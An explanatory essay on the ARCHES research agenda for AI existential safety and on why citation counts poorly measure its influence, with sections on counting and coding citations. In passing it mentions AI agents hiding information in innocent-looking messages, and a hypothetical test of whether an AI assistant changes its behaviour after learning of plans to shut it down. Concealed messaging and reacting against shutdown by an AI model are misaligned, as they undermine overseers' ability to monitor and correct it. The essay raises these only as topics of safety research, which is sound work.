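# Why citation counts mislead when scoring the ARCHES research agenda

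## What ARCHES proposed and three kinds of influence

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), is a research agenda for how technical work in artificial intelligence could lower the chance that AI causes human extinction. It is about a hundred pages long, excluding references, and describes 29 research directions, which range from methods for inspecting the inside of a neural network to criteria for deciding which AI laboratories need outside oversight. Earlier agendas, such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), dealt with accidents or with getting AI systems to do what their users intend, and Critch and Krueger knew of none that discussed extinction at length. They call their subject existential safety to distinguish it from other kinds of safety, such as that of a self-driving car.

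People who fund or plan research may want to know what an agenda like ARCHES achieved. Citation counts are an obvious place to start but an imperfect sign of influence. For ARCHES, influence is also hard to define, because Critch and Krueger offered a new concept, a way of sorting problems, and a list of projects, and a reader could use one of these and ignore the rest.

Critch was a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger was at Mila, an AI institute in Montréal. CHAI announced their report on 30 May 2020, in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety"* (2020), though the title page is dated 11 June. In a follow-up post that November, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch said he had spent two years writing and thinking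 about the report. He and Krueger wrote mainly for AI researchers, at any level, who already had some interest in existential safety and wanted to start technical work on it. They also hoped that experts would find some use in the report's categories and research directions. Some of those experts had helped form the ideas. In the acknowledgements, Critch thanks eighteen people for conversations of at least three hours each, including Nick Bostrom, Paul Christiano, Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Some of the thinking in ARCHES had therefore spread through conversation before there was a paper to cite.

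### Prepotence

ARCHES introduces the concept of prepotence. Critch and Krueger call an AI system or technology prepotent if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat, which for now is the Earth, and the transformation meets two conditions. First, it must be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Second, no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse it, even if they all suddenly agreed that it should stop. Steering the transformation into a different form does not count as stopping it.

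The first condition on its own roughly matches "transformative AI", a term from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. If AI systems took over most of the world's farming and manufacturing within ten years, but governments could still switch them off and go back to earlier methods, the technology would be transformative but not prepotent.

The philosopher Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. Critch and Krueger accept that such a system would probably be prepotent, but they think a system could get beyond human control with much less. They name three capabilities that might each be enough: doing science and engineering better than all human experts together, copying itself and using up resources faster than people can react, or manipulating nations into giving up control. They illustrate the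 second with a virus that can kill a large animal by getting past its immune system, without being more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense. They also avoided starting from superintelligence because Bostrom's arguments seem to assume AI systems that behave roughly like rational agents. Prepotence doesn't require that assumption. An economy of automated companies could be prepotent even if nobody would describe it as one mind with a goal.

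Critch and Krueger use the term "misaligned prepotent AI" only for technology whose deployment would make the Earth unsurvivable for humans, so prepotence does not by definition mean extinction. They connect the two with what they call the Human Fragility Argument. People need a narrow range of temperature, air, water and food, and most possible states of the Earth fall outside that range, so an unstoppable transformation would probably end up outside it too unless people had taken care to make it safe. Critch and Krueger leave open how much care would be enough.

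ARCHES then sorts the ways such a deployment could happen into five types of risk. In the first, no single team is responsible for the technology. In the other four, a team is responsible, but it fails to recognize that the technology is prepotent, fails to recognize that it is misaligned, has it released against the team's wishes, or releases it on purpose. Four social conditions make these risks more likely: development races, the economic displacement of humans, human enfeeblement through reliance on machines, and a public conversation too damaged to deal with the problem. Most of the 29 directions refer back to this scheme, which a later author could also borrow on its own.

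### The delegation taxonomy

Critch and Krueger treat the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, in which people hand a task to one or more systems. The taxonomy sorts cases by the number of humans and the number of AI systems, and each label gives the number of humans first. A traveller who asks a digital assistant to book a trip is a single/single case. A shop owner who runs a fleet of delivery robots is a single/multi case. Residents of an apartment building who share one AI system that sets the heating are a multi/single case. Rush-hour traffic among self-driving cars from rival makers, each carrying its own passengers, is a multi/multi case.

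Deciding what counts as one human or one AI system takes some judgement. A "single human" may be a company or a government if it is organized well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. AI systems count as separate when each handles a lot of information internally and exchanges comparatively little with the others.

Across these four cases run three human capabilities:

- Comprehension is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. The traveller can see why the assistant prefers one flight to another.
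- Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do, such as a budget and a dislike of early departures.
- Control is the ability to keep or regain command of the situation when the other two fail. The traveller can cancel the credit card.

The taxonomy is also part of an argument. Once one person can delegate effectively to one powerful system, other people will want a share in controlling it, and its makers or their competitors will have reason to produce copies. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis. If it is right, a solution to the single/single case will soon be used in a multi/multi world it was not designed for. In his follow-up post, Critch wrote that about half his motivation for the post was the worry that alignment research, which usually focuses on one human and one system, would not be enough for existential safety.

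Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments on Critch's post. He argued that methods for aligning a system with one person could also serve an organization, and that AI systems representing individuals could take part in markets and democracies much as people do. On that view, existing institutions supported by good AI might handle a large part of the multi/multi case. Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful agent does not by itself make a society better able to survive, and that systems need a structure that lets them fit into society safely. This disagreement affects how useful the taxonomy is, but someone could adopt its four labels without taking a side.

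### The 29 directions

The taxonomy and the three capabilities together make a grid of twelve cells. The contents pages of ARCHES show where the research directions fall in this grid.

| Humans/AI systems | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5 (Directions 1–5) | 3 (6–8) | 4 (9–12) | 12 |
| Single/multi | 4 (13–16) | 4 (17–20) | 0 | 8 |
| Multi/single | 1 (21) | 3 (22–24) | 1 (25) | 5 |
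| Multi/multi | 1 (26) | 1 (27) | 2 (28–29) | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 7 | 29 |

Twenty of the 29 directions involve a single human stakeholder, even though the report's lead author was very worried about the other cases. This is partly because Critch and Krueger discuss a direction that is useful in several cells only in the earliest one, reasoning that discoveries about simple cases carry over to complicated ones. Direction 1, transparency and explainability, is in the single/single row, although a committee or a regulator would want it just as much. The state of the field probably played a part too. *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a reader's post on the forum LessWrong, says that the directions move from concrete computer science towards broad questions about groups and decisions, and that almost all safety work up to then had concerned the single/single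 case.

Critch and Krueger do describe problems that arise only in single/multi control. For example, a shutdown procedure that is safe for one system may be dangerous when every system follows it at once, just as a hospital can spare one sick doctor but not all of them. They left the cell empty because they found no research direction concrete enough to list, and they invited readers to find one. A later paper on shutting down a fleet of AI agents could therefore answer ARCHES directly and still match none of its 29 numbered directions.

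Each direction has an entry of a page or more, built from the same set of parts, though some entries leave out a part and a few add a historical note. The entry for Direction 2, calibrated confidence reports, includes all the main parts. The goal of this direction is AI systems whose stated confidence matches their record, so that roughly 90 percent of the statements a system rates 90 percent likely turn out to be true. The entry begins with a "social analogue", in which an investor learns that only 65 percent of the tips a salesman called near-certain paid off. A "scenario-driven motivation" then connects the work to extinction by arguing that anyone deploying a powerful system should first have a trustworthy estimate of the probability that it is aligned or not prepotent. The "instrumental motivation" lists other directions that would benefit, in this case corrigibility (a system's willingness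 to accept correction), deference to humans, and a form of human oversight for hierarchies of AI systems. The "actionability" part describes existing research to build on. The "consideration of side effects" covers the possibility that better calibration would speed up AI development and then fail to work on the most powerful systems.

The section on side effects was unusual for computer science at the time. Critch and Krueger present the 29 entries partly as a first, very rough method for judging the risks and benefits of research. A reader could also learn this method from the paper without working on any of the directions.

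### Why the agenda is hard to score

Scoring ARCHES by counting the directions people later worked on would produce an impressive number that means very little. Critch and Krueger chose directions for their potential use to existential safety and deliberately drew them from different areas of AI. They did not require a direction to be relevant only to safety, and they say many seem likely to attract work for entirely unrelated reasons. For example, companies want to know what their customers prefer (Direction 6), and hacking gives everyone a reason to care about tampering (Direction 28).

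In the follow-up post, Critch scored ten research areas for neglect, with higher numbers for more neglected areas. He gave interpretability, which corresponds closely to Direction 1, 6 out of 10 in 2020 and expected its score to fall to 2 by 2030. He gave preference learning 1 and expected it to fall to 0. Critch therefore predicted growth in both areas, so growth after 2020 is poor evidence that the report caused it.

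The "actionability" parts also make influence harder to trace, since they are meant to show that work on a direction can start from existing work. For Direction 2, Critch and Krueger cite seven then-recent papers on calibration in a single sentence, and they describe preference learning as already an active area with commercial uses. A 2022 paper on either topic may build on the same earlier work without drawing on ARCHES. By contrast, Critch and Krueger found very little existing research for Direction 12, which concerns games between players who can partly or fully inspect one another's reasoning, so new work there would stand out more. But that entry builds on a paper Critch published in 2019, so a newcomer might have followed that paper rather than the agenda.

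Critch and Krueger also state that they do not argue for any prioritization among the 29 directions in ARCHES, so someone who finds real uptake of three of them cannot tell from ARCHES whether those three were important or marginal. In a follow-up post, Critch scored ten areas for helpfulness to existential safety, giving interpretability 8 out of 10 and preference learning 1, but these scores do not rank the ARCHES directions. He calls them entirely subjective, and they apply to broad areas in which groups of people were already working, which he explicitly distinguishes from research directions. Some of the ten areas, such as fairness in machine learning, have no direction of their own in ARCHES, and many of the 29 directions have no score.

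On the web page for Critch and Krueger's *ARCHES* (2020), Critch wrote that he had two goals in coauthoring it. He wanted to represent how diverse and complex the connections are between AI research and existential safety, and to introduce the concept of prepotence. Neither goal requires anyone to take up a particular research direction. Judged by these goals, *ARCHES* could succeed even if nobody ever started a project because of it, provided that researchers came to see the connections and found the concept useful. The statement is Critch's alone, though, and it doesn't show that uptake is irrelevant. Both authors say in the preface that they want to help researchers begin thinking about the problems, and they plainly hoped that some would go further. Still, a score based only on the 29 directions would measure something Critch did not list among his aims.

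### Three kinds of influence, or apparent influence

A fair assessment must distinguish three relations between ARCHES and a later piece of work. The examples below are invented unless they name a source.

**Framing influence** means that later work adopts a concept, distinction or argument from ARCHES, but ARCHES doesn't lead it to pursue any of the report's research directions. For example, a law journal article on who should pay when AI systems cause damage might use the four delegation cases to organize its argument and credit ARCHES for them, but propose no technical research. ARCHES would have shaped how the article divides up the problem without advancing any of the 29 directions.

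Something close to this happened within months. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blog post from October 2020, uses ARCHES's distinction between safety and existential safety. Its author remarks that people could learn to build safe autonomous vehicles and still go extinct from the combined effects of many interacting AI systems. The first summaries also emphasized the concepts. Rohin Shah, one of the eighteen people in the ARCHES acknowledgements, summarized the report for the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research, but left out the research directions. A note on the LessWrong page for *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* explains that including them would have made the summary too long, and that the introduction and categorization seemed more important on average. The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview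 with Critch spent about eighteen minutes on research areas that commercial incentives might neglect, but most of its chapter headings concern existential safety, prepotence and delegation, and none names any of the 29 directions. Many people may therefore have first encountered ARCHES as a set of concepts.

**Direction-level uptake** means that later work pursues a particular direction at least partly because ARCHES proposed it. Suppose two doctoral students are planning a thesis on something else when they read Direction 21, on privacy for committees that oversee an AI system. They instead build a test in which a committee's AI assistant accidentally receives the minutes of a private meeting about shutting it down, and they measure whether its behaviour changes. The definition includes "at least partly" because research projects rarely have one cause. The students may also have had a supervisor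 who liked the idea and a grant that fit.

**Independent convergence** means that later work matches a direction but would have been done in much the same way without ARCHES. For example, a team at a bank might publish a method that makes a model's confidence in its loan decisions more accurate, because the bank's auditors demanded it. The paper fits Direction 2 almost perfectly. It would still be convergence if the team added a reference to ARCHES just before publication because a reviewer asked for more background.

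The last two definitions cannot both apply to the same piece of work, but a project usually has several pieces. For example, a laboratory that trains groups of AI agents might want to read the messages they exchange simply because its engineers cannot find the bugs otherwise. The work matches Direction 14, interpretable machine language, and at this stage it is independent convergence. When the researchers write it up, they use the concept of prepotence to explain why unreadable messages could become dangerous, which is framing influence. One of them then reads the entry for Direction 14, finds the warning that agents might hide information inside messages that look innocent to humans, and adds an experiment to test for that, which is direction-level uptake. A single label for the whole project would give ARCHES too much or too little credit, so the unit to classify is the particular concept,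 question or experiment, and the same paper can appear under all three headings.

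## Counting the citations and what the count leaves out

Sorting later work into these three kinds requires a list of that work. The papers that cite ARCHES are the easiest to find. A search engine can count them in seconds, but a reliable count takes longer, and even a careful one is weak evidence about any single research direction.

### Building the list of citing works

No citation index is complete. Google Scholar crawls the web for anything that looks like scholarship, so it includes preprints, theses and reports, along with some duplicates and documents that aren't scholarly. Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex also cover preprints, and both let users download records in bulk. Scopus and Web of Science mainly cover selected journals, conference proceedings and books. ARCHES came out as a preprint, so their main collections may not have a full record for it. In that case, a searcher has to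 look for it in the reference lists of the papers those two indexes do cover.

The same report can therefore have five different totals on the same day without any of them being wrong. Google Scholar's total is usually the highest because it counts kinds of documents that Scopus and Web of Science leave out. The indexes also process new papers at different speeds. Aggregator sites, such as researcher profiles, often copy a total from one index without giving the date, so the searcher should check the index itself rather than rely on the copied figure.

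The next step is to download the citing works themselves from each index, all on one day, and merge the lists. Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019), in *What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, did something similar when collecting studies for a review of research on citations. Their keyword search produced 124 papers from Scopus, 55 from Web of Science and 9 from the medical index PubMed. Of these 188 records, 57 were duplicates, which left 131 papers. Adding the three totals would have overstated the number of distinct papers by more than 40 percent. After screening, they kept only 29 of the 131, then found another 12 by browsing the reference lists of relevant papers. Browsing reference lists is worth doing for ARCHES too, since an index can miss a citation in a paper it covers.

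Duplicate entries can also split the citations of ARCHES itself. Critch and Krueger's web page offers a reference to copy, which lists Critch's own website as the place of publication and gives no number from the preprint server arXiv. An author who copies it creates a different entry from one who takes the reference from arXiv. Link posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum also have their own addresses. An index may treat these as separate works and divide the citations among them, so a searcher should look for the full title, for "ARCHES" together with "Critch", and for each known address. Critch's follow-up post about research areas is a different work, and its citations should be counted separately.

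Some references contain mistakes. *Citation Analysis*, Nicolaisen's review of theories about why people cite, describes a comparison of about 4,500 papers with some 25,000 articles that cited them. Almost 10 percent of the citations had a discrepancy in the title, the author's name or the page number. Authors also copy one another's errors. When a 1975 textbook got one word wrong in the title of an article, 23 percent of the later papers that cited both the book and the article had the same wrong title. Copying a reference doesn't prove that someone skipped the article, but it shows that people can copy references without checking them against the original.

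Anyone counting citations must also decide which formats to include. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel's collection of research on the safety of transformative AI, offers definitions that would work for ARCHES. A manuscript is an unreviewed paper that its authors intend for academic publication or have posted on a preprint server. A white paper has an institution's endorsement but no outside review. A thesis has been through a university graduate program. Web content includes blog posts, forum posts, wikis and press releases.

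A sensible rule for ARCHES is to include manuscripts, white papers and theses in the main total, each labeled by type, and to count web content separately. Leaving out preprints would remove much of the field. Theses deserve a close look because a doctoral student looking for a topic is close to the reader Critch and Krueger had in mind. Forum posts are harder to count because most indexes exclude them and they often link to a work instead of citing it formally. *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, for example, is entirely about the report but would add nothing to a Scopus total.

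The choice of which formats to count can reverse a trend. Riedel and Deibel had 92 technical safety papers from 2019 in their database and 82 from 2020, but when they included blog posts, the total was higher for 2020. They warned that their coverage of posts was haphazard and that a typical post is a smaller piece of research than a typical paper.

Finally, every total needs a date. Riedel and Deibel date a preprint by its first appearance and a published article by its publication, and they note the drawback that an item's date changes when a journal accepts it. For ARCHES it is better to record both dates. The date of first appearance is closer to when the work was done, and if the first preprint doesn't cite ARCHES but the journal version does, ARCHES probably didn't prompt the project. The searcher should also save the full list with the date of the search. Riedel and Deibel's software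 collected totals from Google Scholar but not the dates of individual citations, so they couldn't see how a paper's count had grown.

### Two ways the count goes wrong

Even if the list of citations is clean and dated, using its length to score one of the 29 directions leads to two errors.

ARCHES's citation total includes citations that concern something other than its research directions. A paper may cite ARCHES for the concept of prepotence, for the delegation taxonomy, or as one of several works that take extinction seriously. If 60 papers cited ARCHES and three of them named one direction each (both numbers are invented), at least 26 of the 29 directions would not be named by any citing paper. Using the total as the score would still credit every direction with 60 citations.

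The method fails even under a much more generous assumption. If half of the 60 papers each named one direction at random, the directions would average about one citation each, but chance alone would leave about ten of the 29 with none (29 × (28/29)³⁰ ≈ 10). A direction with two citations might then look more successful than one with none, even though the only difference was luck.

Second, the count misses work that ARCHES influenced but that cites a later paper or nothing at all. Suppose Direction 21, on committee privacy, led to four projects. One team cites ARCHES, two cite a newer paper that developed the idea further, and the fourth works at a company and never publishes. The count for Direction 21 is then one, and it would be zero if the first team had also chosen the newer paper. Critch's own follow-up post covers a lot of the same ground and is much shorter, so a student who chose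 a topic after reading it might reasonably cite only the post.

Physics offers some evidence on how common this is. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, used software to find phrases that point unmistakably to a particular discovery, such as "quantum discord", a term from quantum physics. They counted a hidden citation when a paper used the phrase but did not cite the work that introduced the idea. They found hidden citations in 343 topics, with about one for every ordinary citation on average, although they describe their figures for individual papers as provisional. In three of the four topics they examined closely, about 60 percent of the hidden citations came from papers that cited another work, such as a review, a textbook or an application of the idea, which did cite the original.

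This ratio can't simply be applied to ARCHES. The physics papers behind these topics averaged 434 ordinary citations each, against 1.4 for all the physics papers in the collection, so Meng and colleagues were mostly studying famous discoveries. These ideas also had their own names. They found that a work gathers hidden citations only if experts connect a phrase with that work and hardly any other, which rules out general terms like "quantum mechanics".

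ARCHES uses both distinctive and generic phrases. A full-text search for "prepotent AI" might find authors who use the concept without citing ARCHES. (Searching for "prepotent" alone would bring up many psychology papers, in which a prepotent response is a habitual one that a person has to suppress.) But a search for "transparency" or "preference learning" would mostly find people who have never heard of ARCHES. The missing citations are therefore easier to recover for framing influence than for direction-level uptake, which is what a score for a direction is supposed to measure.

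The first error makes a score too high and the second makes it too low. We have no reason to expect them to cancel out, because their sizes depend on unrelated things, such as how many people found the word "prepotence" useful and whether someone wrote a better introduction to committee privacy.

### What does a citation measure?

An older debate about citations in general underlies these problems, and Tahamtan and Bornmann describe its two traditional positions. The normative theory, which comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, holds that scientists cite mainly to credit their colleagues, which would make a citation count a fairly direct measure of intellectual debts. The social-constructivist theory holds that they also cite to persuade, because a reference to a well-known work makes a claim look solid and helps to defend it against critics. A count would then partly measure how useful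 a work is as support.

One way to investigate is to read the references and judge what each one contributes. The physicist Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan did this in *Some Results on the Function and Quality of Citations* (1975). According to Nicolaisen, they classified 706 references in 30 articles on theoretical high-energy physics published in *Physical Review* between 1968 and 1972. They judged 41 percent to be perfunctory, meaning the citing paper did not really need them, and 14 percent to be negative.

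The 41 percent share of perfunctory references evidently depends on which literature is sampled and how the references are classified. Daryl Chubin and Soumyo Moitra used a different scheme on 43 physics articles from 1968 and 1969, and found only 20 percent of references nonessential and 5 percent negative. Murugesan and Moravcsik (1978) later reported in *Variation of the nature of citation measures with journals and scientific specialties* that their original scheme passed tests of reproducibility, but they also found differences between specialties and between parts of the world. Subtracting 41 percent from ARCHES's total therefore would not give a sound measure of its influence.

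Chubin and Moitra also made the more basic objection that you can't tell from reading an article why its author chose a reference, so they suggested asking the author. An engineer may base a whole project on a paper but mention it in only half a sentence.

*How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest survey of how much references influence the papers that cite them. In early 2018, the team emailed 63,049 corresponding authors on papers from 2015 and asked each about two references in their own paper. They received 9,380 completed surveys covering 17,154 references in 15 fields. The main question was how much the reference had influenced the paper's research choices, on a five-point scale. The second point, "minor", meant the reference had affected a small part, such as a few sentences in the discussion. The fourth,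 "major", meant it had affected a core part, such as the choice of theory or method. The fifth meant it had motivated the entire project.

Teplitskiy and colleagues found that, excluding self-citations, 54 percent of references had minor influence or less, and only 17.6 percent reached the top two steps of the scale. The 54 percent is higher than Moravcsik and Murugesan's 41 percent, but the two figures measure different things. A reference that changed a few sentences counts as minor in the survey, while a reader might still judge it necessary to the paper.

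Asking authors has weaknesses too. About 15 percent of those who received the email finished the survey, and they had to remember decisions from several years before. Nicolaisen's deeper criticism of all such studies is that people are often only partly aware of why they found one source relevant and ignored another. Teplitskiy and colleagues tested whether respondents were embarrassed to admit that an obscure paper had influenced them by showing a random 15 percent of them the paper's citation count. If embarrassment had biased the answers, seeing the count should have changed them, but it made no measurable difference to reported influence. This suggests that embarrassment did not distort the answers much, but the test does not address errors of memory.

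The top step of the scale is the most relevant for ARCHES, because a reference that motivated an entire project comes close to direction-level uptake if the citing author was following one of the 29 directions. A critic of counts can therefore point out that the great majority of citations, in every field surveyed, fall far short of what a funder hopes to find.

### The case for counting, and whether it covers ARCHES

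The same survey also contains the best argument for counts. Teplitskiy and colleagues compared references within each author's answers, so that authors who readily called references influential would not distort the result. They estimated that a reference with a single citation had a 6.2 percent chance of having had a major influence on the person citing it. The chance was 15.6 percent for a reference with 1,000 citations and 20.6 percent for one with 10,000. If citations to famous papers were mostly name-dropping, the chance should have fallen as citations rose.

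It isn't clear how much of this comes from the counts themselves and how much from better papers attracting both more citations and more careful readers. The survey's experiment suggests that the counts play some role. Respondents who saw that a paper was in the bottom half of its field for citations rated its quality lower than those who did not, while seeing that a paper was in the top half made little difference. The effects were modest, and Teplitskiy and colleagues suspect that real differences in quality matter more.

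Even so, Duede (2022) wrote in *Wha …?*, a plain-language account of the survey, that the likelihood of significant influence doesn't really rise until a paper's citations reach the high hundreds or thousands. Unless ARCHES's merged total is that large, this higher likelihood does not apply to it.

ETO's *AI safety*, a page of statistics from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, gives an average of 45 citations for AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022, using data last updated in December 2024. The average covers an estimated 31,270 articles, so the page's definition of AI safety is broad. A few highly cited papers can pull an average up, so the typical article probably has fewer than 45. A current count for ARCHES would also include citations from the two years since the update, which would make ARCHES look slightly better compared with this average than it should.

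Teplitskiy and colleagues do have plenty of data on papers with citation counts in this range. *Supplementary information for How status of research papers* lists a median of 21 citations for the references in their sample, and three quarters of the references had 50 or fewer. They found that in many fields, new citations to papers with anywhere from 0 to 100 citations carry broadly similar influence. In their statistical model, the chance of major influence rises only from about 8.5 percent at 10 citations to 11.6 percent at 100. They conclude that for most papers the citation total is a reasonable stand-in for overall influence.

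This seems to contradict Duede's own summary, that in most cases it is false that citations account for influence, but both can be right. Most individual citations reflect little influence, so a single citation to ARCHES is little evidence that it influenced the citing paper. But if the influential citations are spread fairly evenly among papers of similar size, a paper with 80 citations has probably influenced more projects than a paper with 20. Citation counts are therefore somewhat useful for comparing ARCHES as a whole with another agenda of the same age, as long as the other agenda doesn't have a much wider audience. Riedel and Deibel noticed that papers on the border of their subject, such as those on autonomous vehicles, could dominate a ranking because of their wider audience.

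Even this much may not apply to ARCHES. The survey's 15 fields did not include computer science, and its papers came from a database of journals, whereas ARCHES is a preprint that proposes research instead of reporting results. Authors often cite such a document in an introduction to explain why a problem matters, which could make the share of its citations that reflect major influence lower than average. The share could also be higher, because an agenda is meant to start projects. The survey has no separate figures for agendas.

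If the overall rate applied, a hypothetical paper with 60 citations would have strongly influenced about ten or eleven of the works citing it, though with so few citations the number could easily fall anywhere from five to sixteen. Ten projects would be a respectable result for a research agenda, but all ten might have taken their theory from the section on prepotence rather than from any of the agenda's research directions.

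## How to code a citing passage

To find out whether a paper borrowed a concept from ARCHES or took its research question from one of the 29 directions, someone has to read the passages that cite the report. In citation-context coding, a coder reads each citing passage, meaning the sentence or sentences around the reference, and uses written rules to sort it into categories. The rules should be clear enough that a second coder usually sorts the passage the same way.

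### What to read

Each mention of ARCHES gets its own code, rather than each paper. A paper may list ARCHES among other agendas in its introduction and use the definition of prepotence four pages later, and a single code for the paper would hide one of these. *A Meta-analysis of Semantic Classification of Citations* (Kunnath, Herrmannova and colleagues, 2021), a review of 60 articles, points out this weakness in Chubin and Moitra's 1975 scheme, which gave each reference one category no matter how many times it appeared.

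In *The Research of Paper Influence Based on Citation Context*, Liu, Ding and colleagues coded 228 sentences citing one paper by the neuroscientist John O'Keefe on brain cells that track an animal's location. They classed half of the sentences as related work mentioned without comment, and none as negative. The sentences came from 200 papers, so if ARCHES is similar, most citing papers will contain only one passage to code. Coders should still report mentions and papers separately, since six mentions of prepotence can come from one paper. The number of mentions is also, according to Kunnath and colleagues, among the strongest predictors of whether a reference was important to the citing paper.

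The citing sentence alone often gives too little context. Kunnath and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Amjad Abu-Jbara and colleagues found that the relevant text often ran to four sentences: one before the citing sentence, the citing sentence, and two after it. But other researchers did just as well with the citing sentence alone, and extra text can bring in unrelated material. A reasonable compromise is to read the four sentences, and the rest of the paragraph only when a phrase such as "this approach" refers to something outside them.

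Authors also return to a source without citing it again. A paper might cite ARCHES once for the word "prepotent" and then use the word for ten pages. The coder should search the full text for "prepotent", "prepotence", "ARCHES", "Critch" and "multi/multi", and add the results to that paper's record. Iqbal, Hassan and colleagues (2021), in *A decade of in-text citation analysis based on natural language processing*, list sentences with several references among the difficulties of manual coding. If a sentence cites one paper for a calibration method and ARCHES for the risk of extinction, only the risk of extinction belongs in the record for ARCHES.

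For each mention, the coder separately records which part of ARCHES the passage uses, what the citation does in the argument, and whether the citing authors include Critch or Krueger. The answers can vary independently. For example, an author can mention a research direction in passing or build a whole argument on prepotence.

The question about authorship takes seconds to answer, and it matters because people tend to build on their own work. Kunnath and colleagues cite a 2013 study of computational linguistics that found self-citations more likely than other citations to serve a real function in the citing paper. Critch and Krueger may also have pursued a direction because they already planned to when they wrote about it. Every result should therefore appear both with and without their own papers.

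### Which part of ARCHES does the passage use?

The codebook below covers this question. The examples are invented.

| Code | When to apply it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepotence | The passage uses the term, or the idea of a transformation that is both huge and unstoppable, and credits ARCHES | A paper on power grids asks whether an automated grid could become prepotent |
| Delegation taxonomy | It uses the four cases, or the division into comprehension, instruction and control | A survey sorts accidents into single/single and multi/multi cases |
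| Risk scenarios | It uses one of the five types of deployment risk or the four hazardous social conditions | An economist cites ARCHES on people losing skills they have handed to machines |
| Many interacting systems | It uses the argument that a catastrophe could come from many systems together, or that solutions for one system won't be enough | A paper on trading software says that no single program need be at fault |
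| List of agendas | It names ARCHES as an example of work on AI risk and takes nothing specific from it | An introduction cites five agendas in one sentence |
| Named direction | It identifies one of the 29 directions and credits ARCHES for proposing it; the coder also records the number | A team says it is building a test that ARCHES called for under Direction 21 |
| Unclear | The coder cannot decide after reading the whole paragraph | A reference to ARCHES follows the words "AI raises many questions" |

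A passage can receive several codes, but "list of agendas" and "unclear" apply only when nothing else fits.

The codes "risk scenarios" and "many interacting systems" are easy to confuse. ARCHES describes a case in which one group runs a powerful AI system that lacks a key ability, and another group releases an open-source algorithm that supplies it. A passage that cites this case to show that no team was responsible belongs under "risk scenarios". ARCHES also discusses the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which competing trading algorithms interacted badly. A passage that cites ARCHES for that kind of harm belongs under "many interacting systems".

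Both coders should first try the codebook on about 15 passages. If many of the passages they mark "unclear" share a recognizable theme, such as the distinction between safety and existential safety, that theme needs its own code.

The hardest boundary is between a paper whose topic resembles a direction and a passage that credits ARCHES for that direction. Almost any paper on interpretability resembles Direction 1, so a coder who accepts resemblance will give popular topics high scores whatever ARCHES contributed. This rule avoids the problem:

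**Use "named direction" only if the passage itself identifies one of the 29 directions and credits ARCHES with proposing it.**

To apply the rule, the coder covers the citing paper's title and abstract and tries to name the direction from the passage alone. Suppose a paper on interpretability says that understanding neural networks may reduce long-term risks, and cites ARCHES and three other works. The passage fits the topic of Direction 1, but it doesn't credit ARCHES with proposing anything, so the coder marks it "list of agendas". The coder can note the resemblance in a separate column that doesn't count toward the score.

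Suppose a paper about a hospital's AI assistant says that Critch and Krueger recommended research on privacy for oversight committees. This passage meets the rule for Direction 21, but it doesn't say that the project began with ARCHES, so the coder also has to record what the citation is for.

### What is the citation for?

Four codes are enough to describe the role ARCHES plays in a citing passage. "Background" means the passage informs the reader, but the argument does not depend on ARCHES. "Use" means the argument relies on a concept or claim from ARCHES. "Starting point" means the passage gives ARCHES as a reason for the paper's question or project. "Disagreement" means the passage disputes something in ARCHES. When both "use" and "starting point" fit, the coder should choose "starting point" so that the more important role is recorded. Only a mention coded as both "named direction" and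 "starting point" is direct textual evidence that the paper took up a specific ARCHES research direction.

Researchers have tried much longer lists. *Towards Fine-grained Citation Function Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2013) uses twelve categories for biomedical papers, including praising a work and thanking the supplier of a material. *A Comparison of DeepSeek and Other LLMs* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses only four for statistics papers: fundamental idea, technical basis, background and comparison. Kunnath and colleagues report that coders agree much less when a scheme is fine-grained, because similar categories overlap. They also describe schemes for computational linguistics by Simone Teufel and colleagues (2006), Cailing Dong and Ulrich Schäfer (2011), and David Jurgens and colleagues (2018).

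Each of these schemes has a category that comes close to "starting point":

| Scheme | Number of categories | Closest category | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teufel and colleagues | 12 | Starting point | 1.5% |
| Dong and Schäfer | 4 | Fundamental idea | 23.8% |
| Li and colleagues | 12 | Based on | 2.8% |
| Jurgens and colleagues | 6 | Motivation | 4.9% |
| Gao and colleagues | 4 | Fundamental idea | 5.7% |

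In four of the five, the share is below 6 percent. Dong and Schäfer's much higher figure is puzzling, because Gao and colleagues used categories with the same four names. The two teams differ in the other direction on "technical basis", with 7 percent for Dong and Schäfer and 26 percent for Gao and colleagues. Perhaps computational linguists and statisticians cite differently, or the two teams drew the line between an idea and a tool in different places. Either way, nobody can take the expected share for ARCHES from another literature. It is probably small, though, which would make it hard to measure.

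### Do two coders agree?

Two people should code the same passages without seeing each other's answers. Both should know ARCHES well, since Iqbal and colleagues warn that coders who are not experts in a field can give unreliable results.

Suppose two coders code 40 passages. Coder A marks 8 as naming a direction, and coder B marks 6, including 5 that coder A also marked.

| | B: names a direction | B: does not | Total |
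|---|---|---|---|
| A: names a direction | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| A: does not | 1 | 31 | 32 |
| Total | 6 | 34 | 40 |

They agree on 36 of the 40 passages (5 + 31), or 90 percent. This figure is high partly because most passages do not name a direction, so two people who mostly answered "no" would often agree without reading anything. If each coder had kept the same totals of "yes" and "no" but assigned them at random, both would say "yes" to 3 percent of passages on average (8/40 × 6/40) and both would say "no" to 68 percent (32/40 × 34/40), giving 71 percent agreement by chance.

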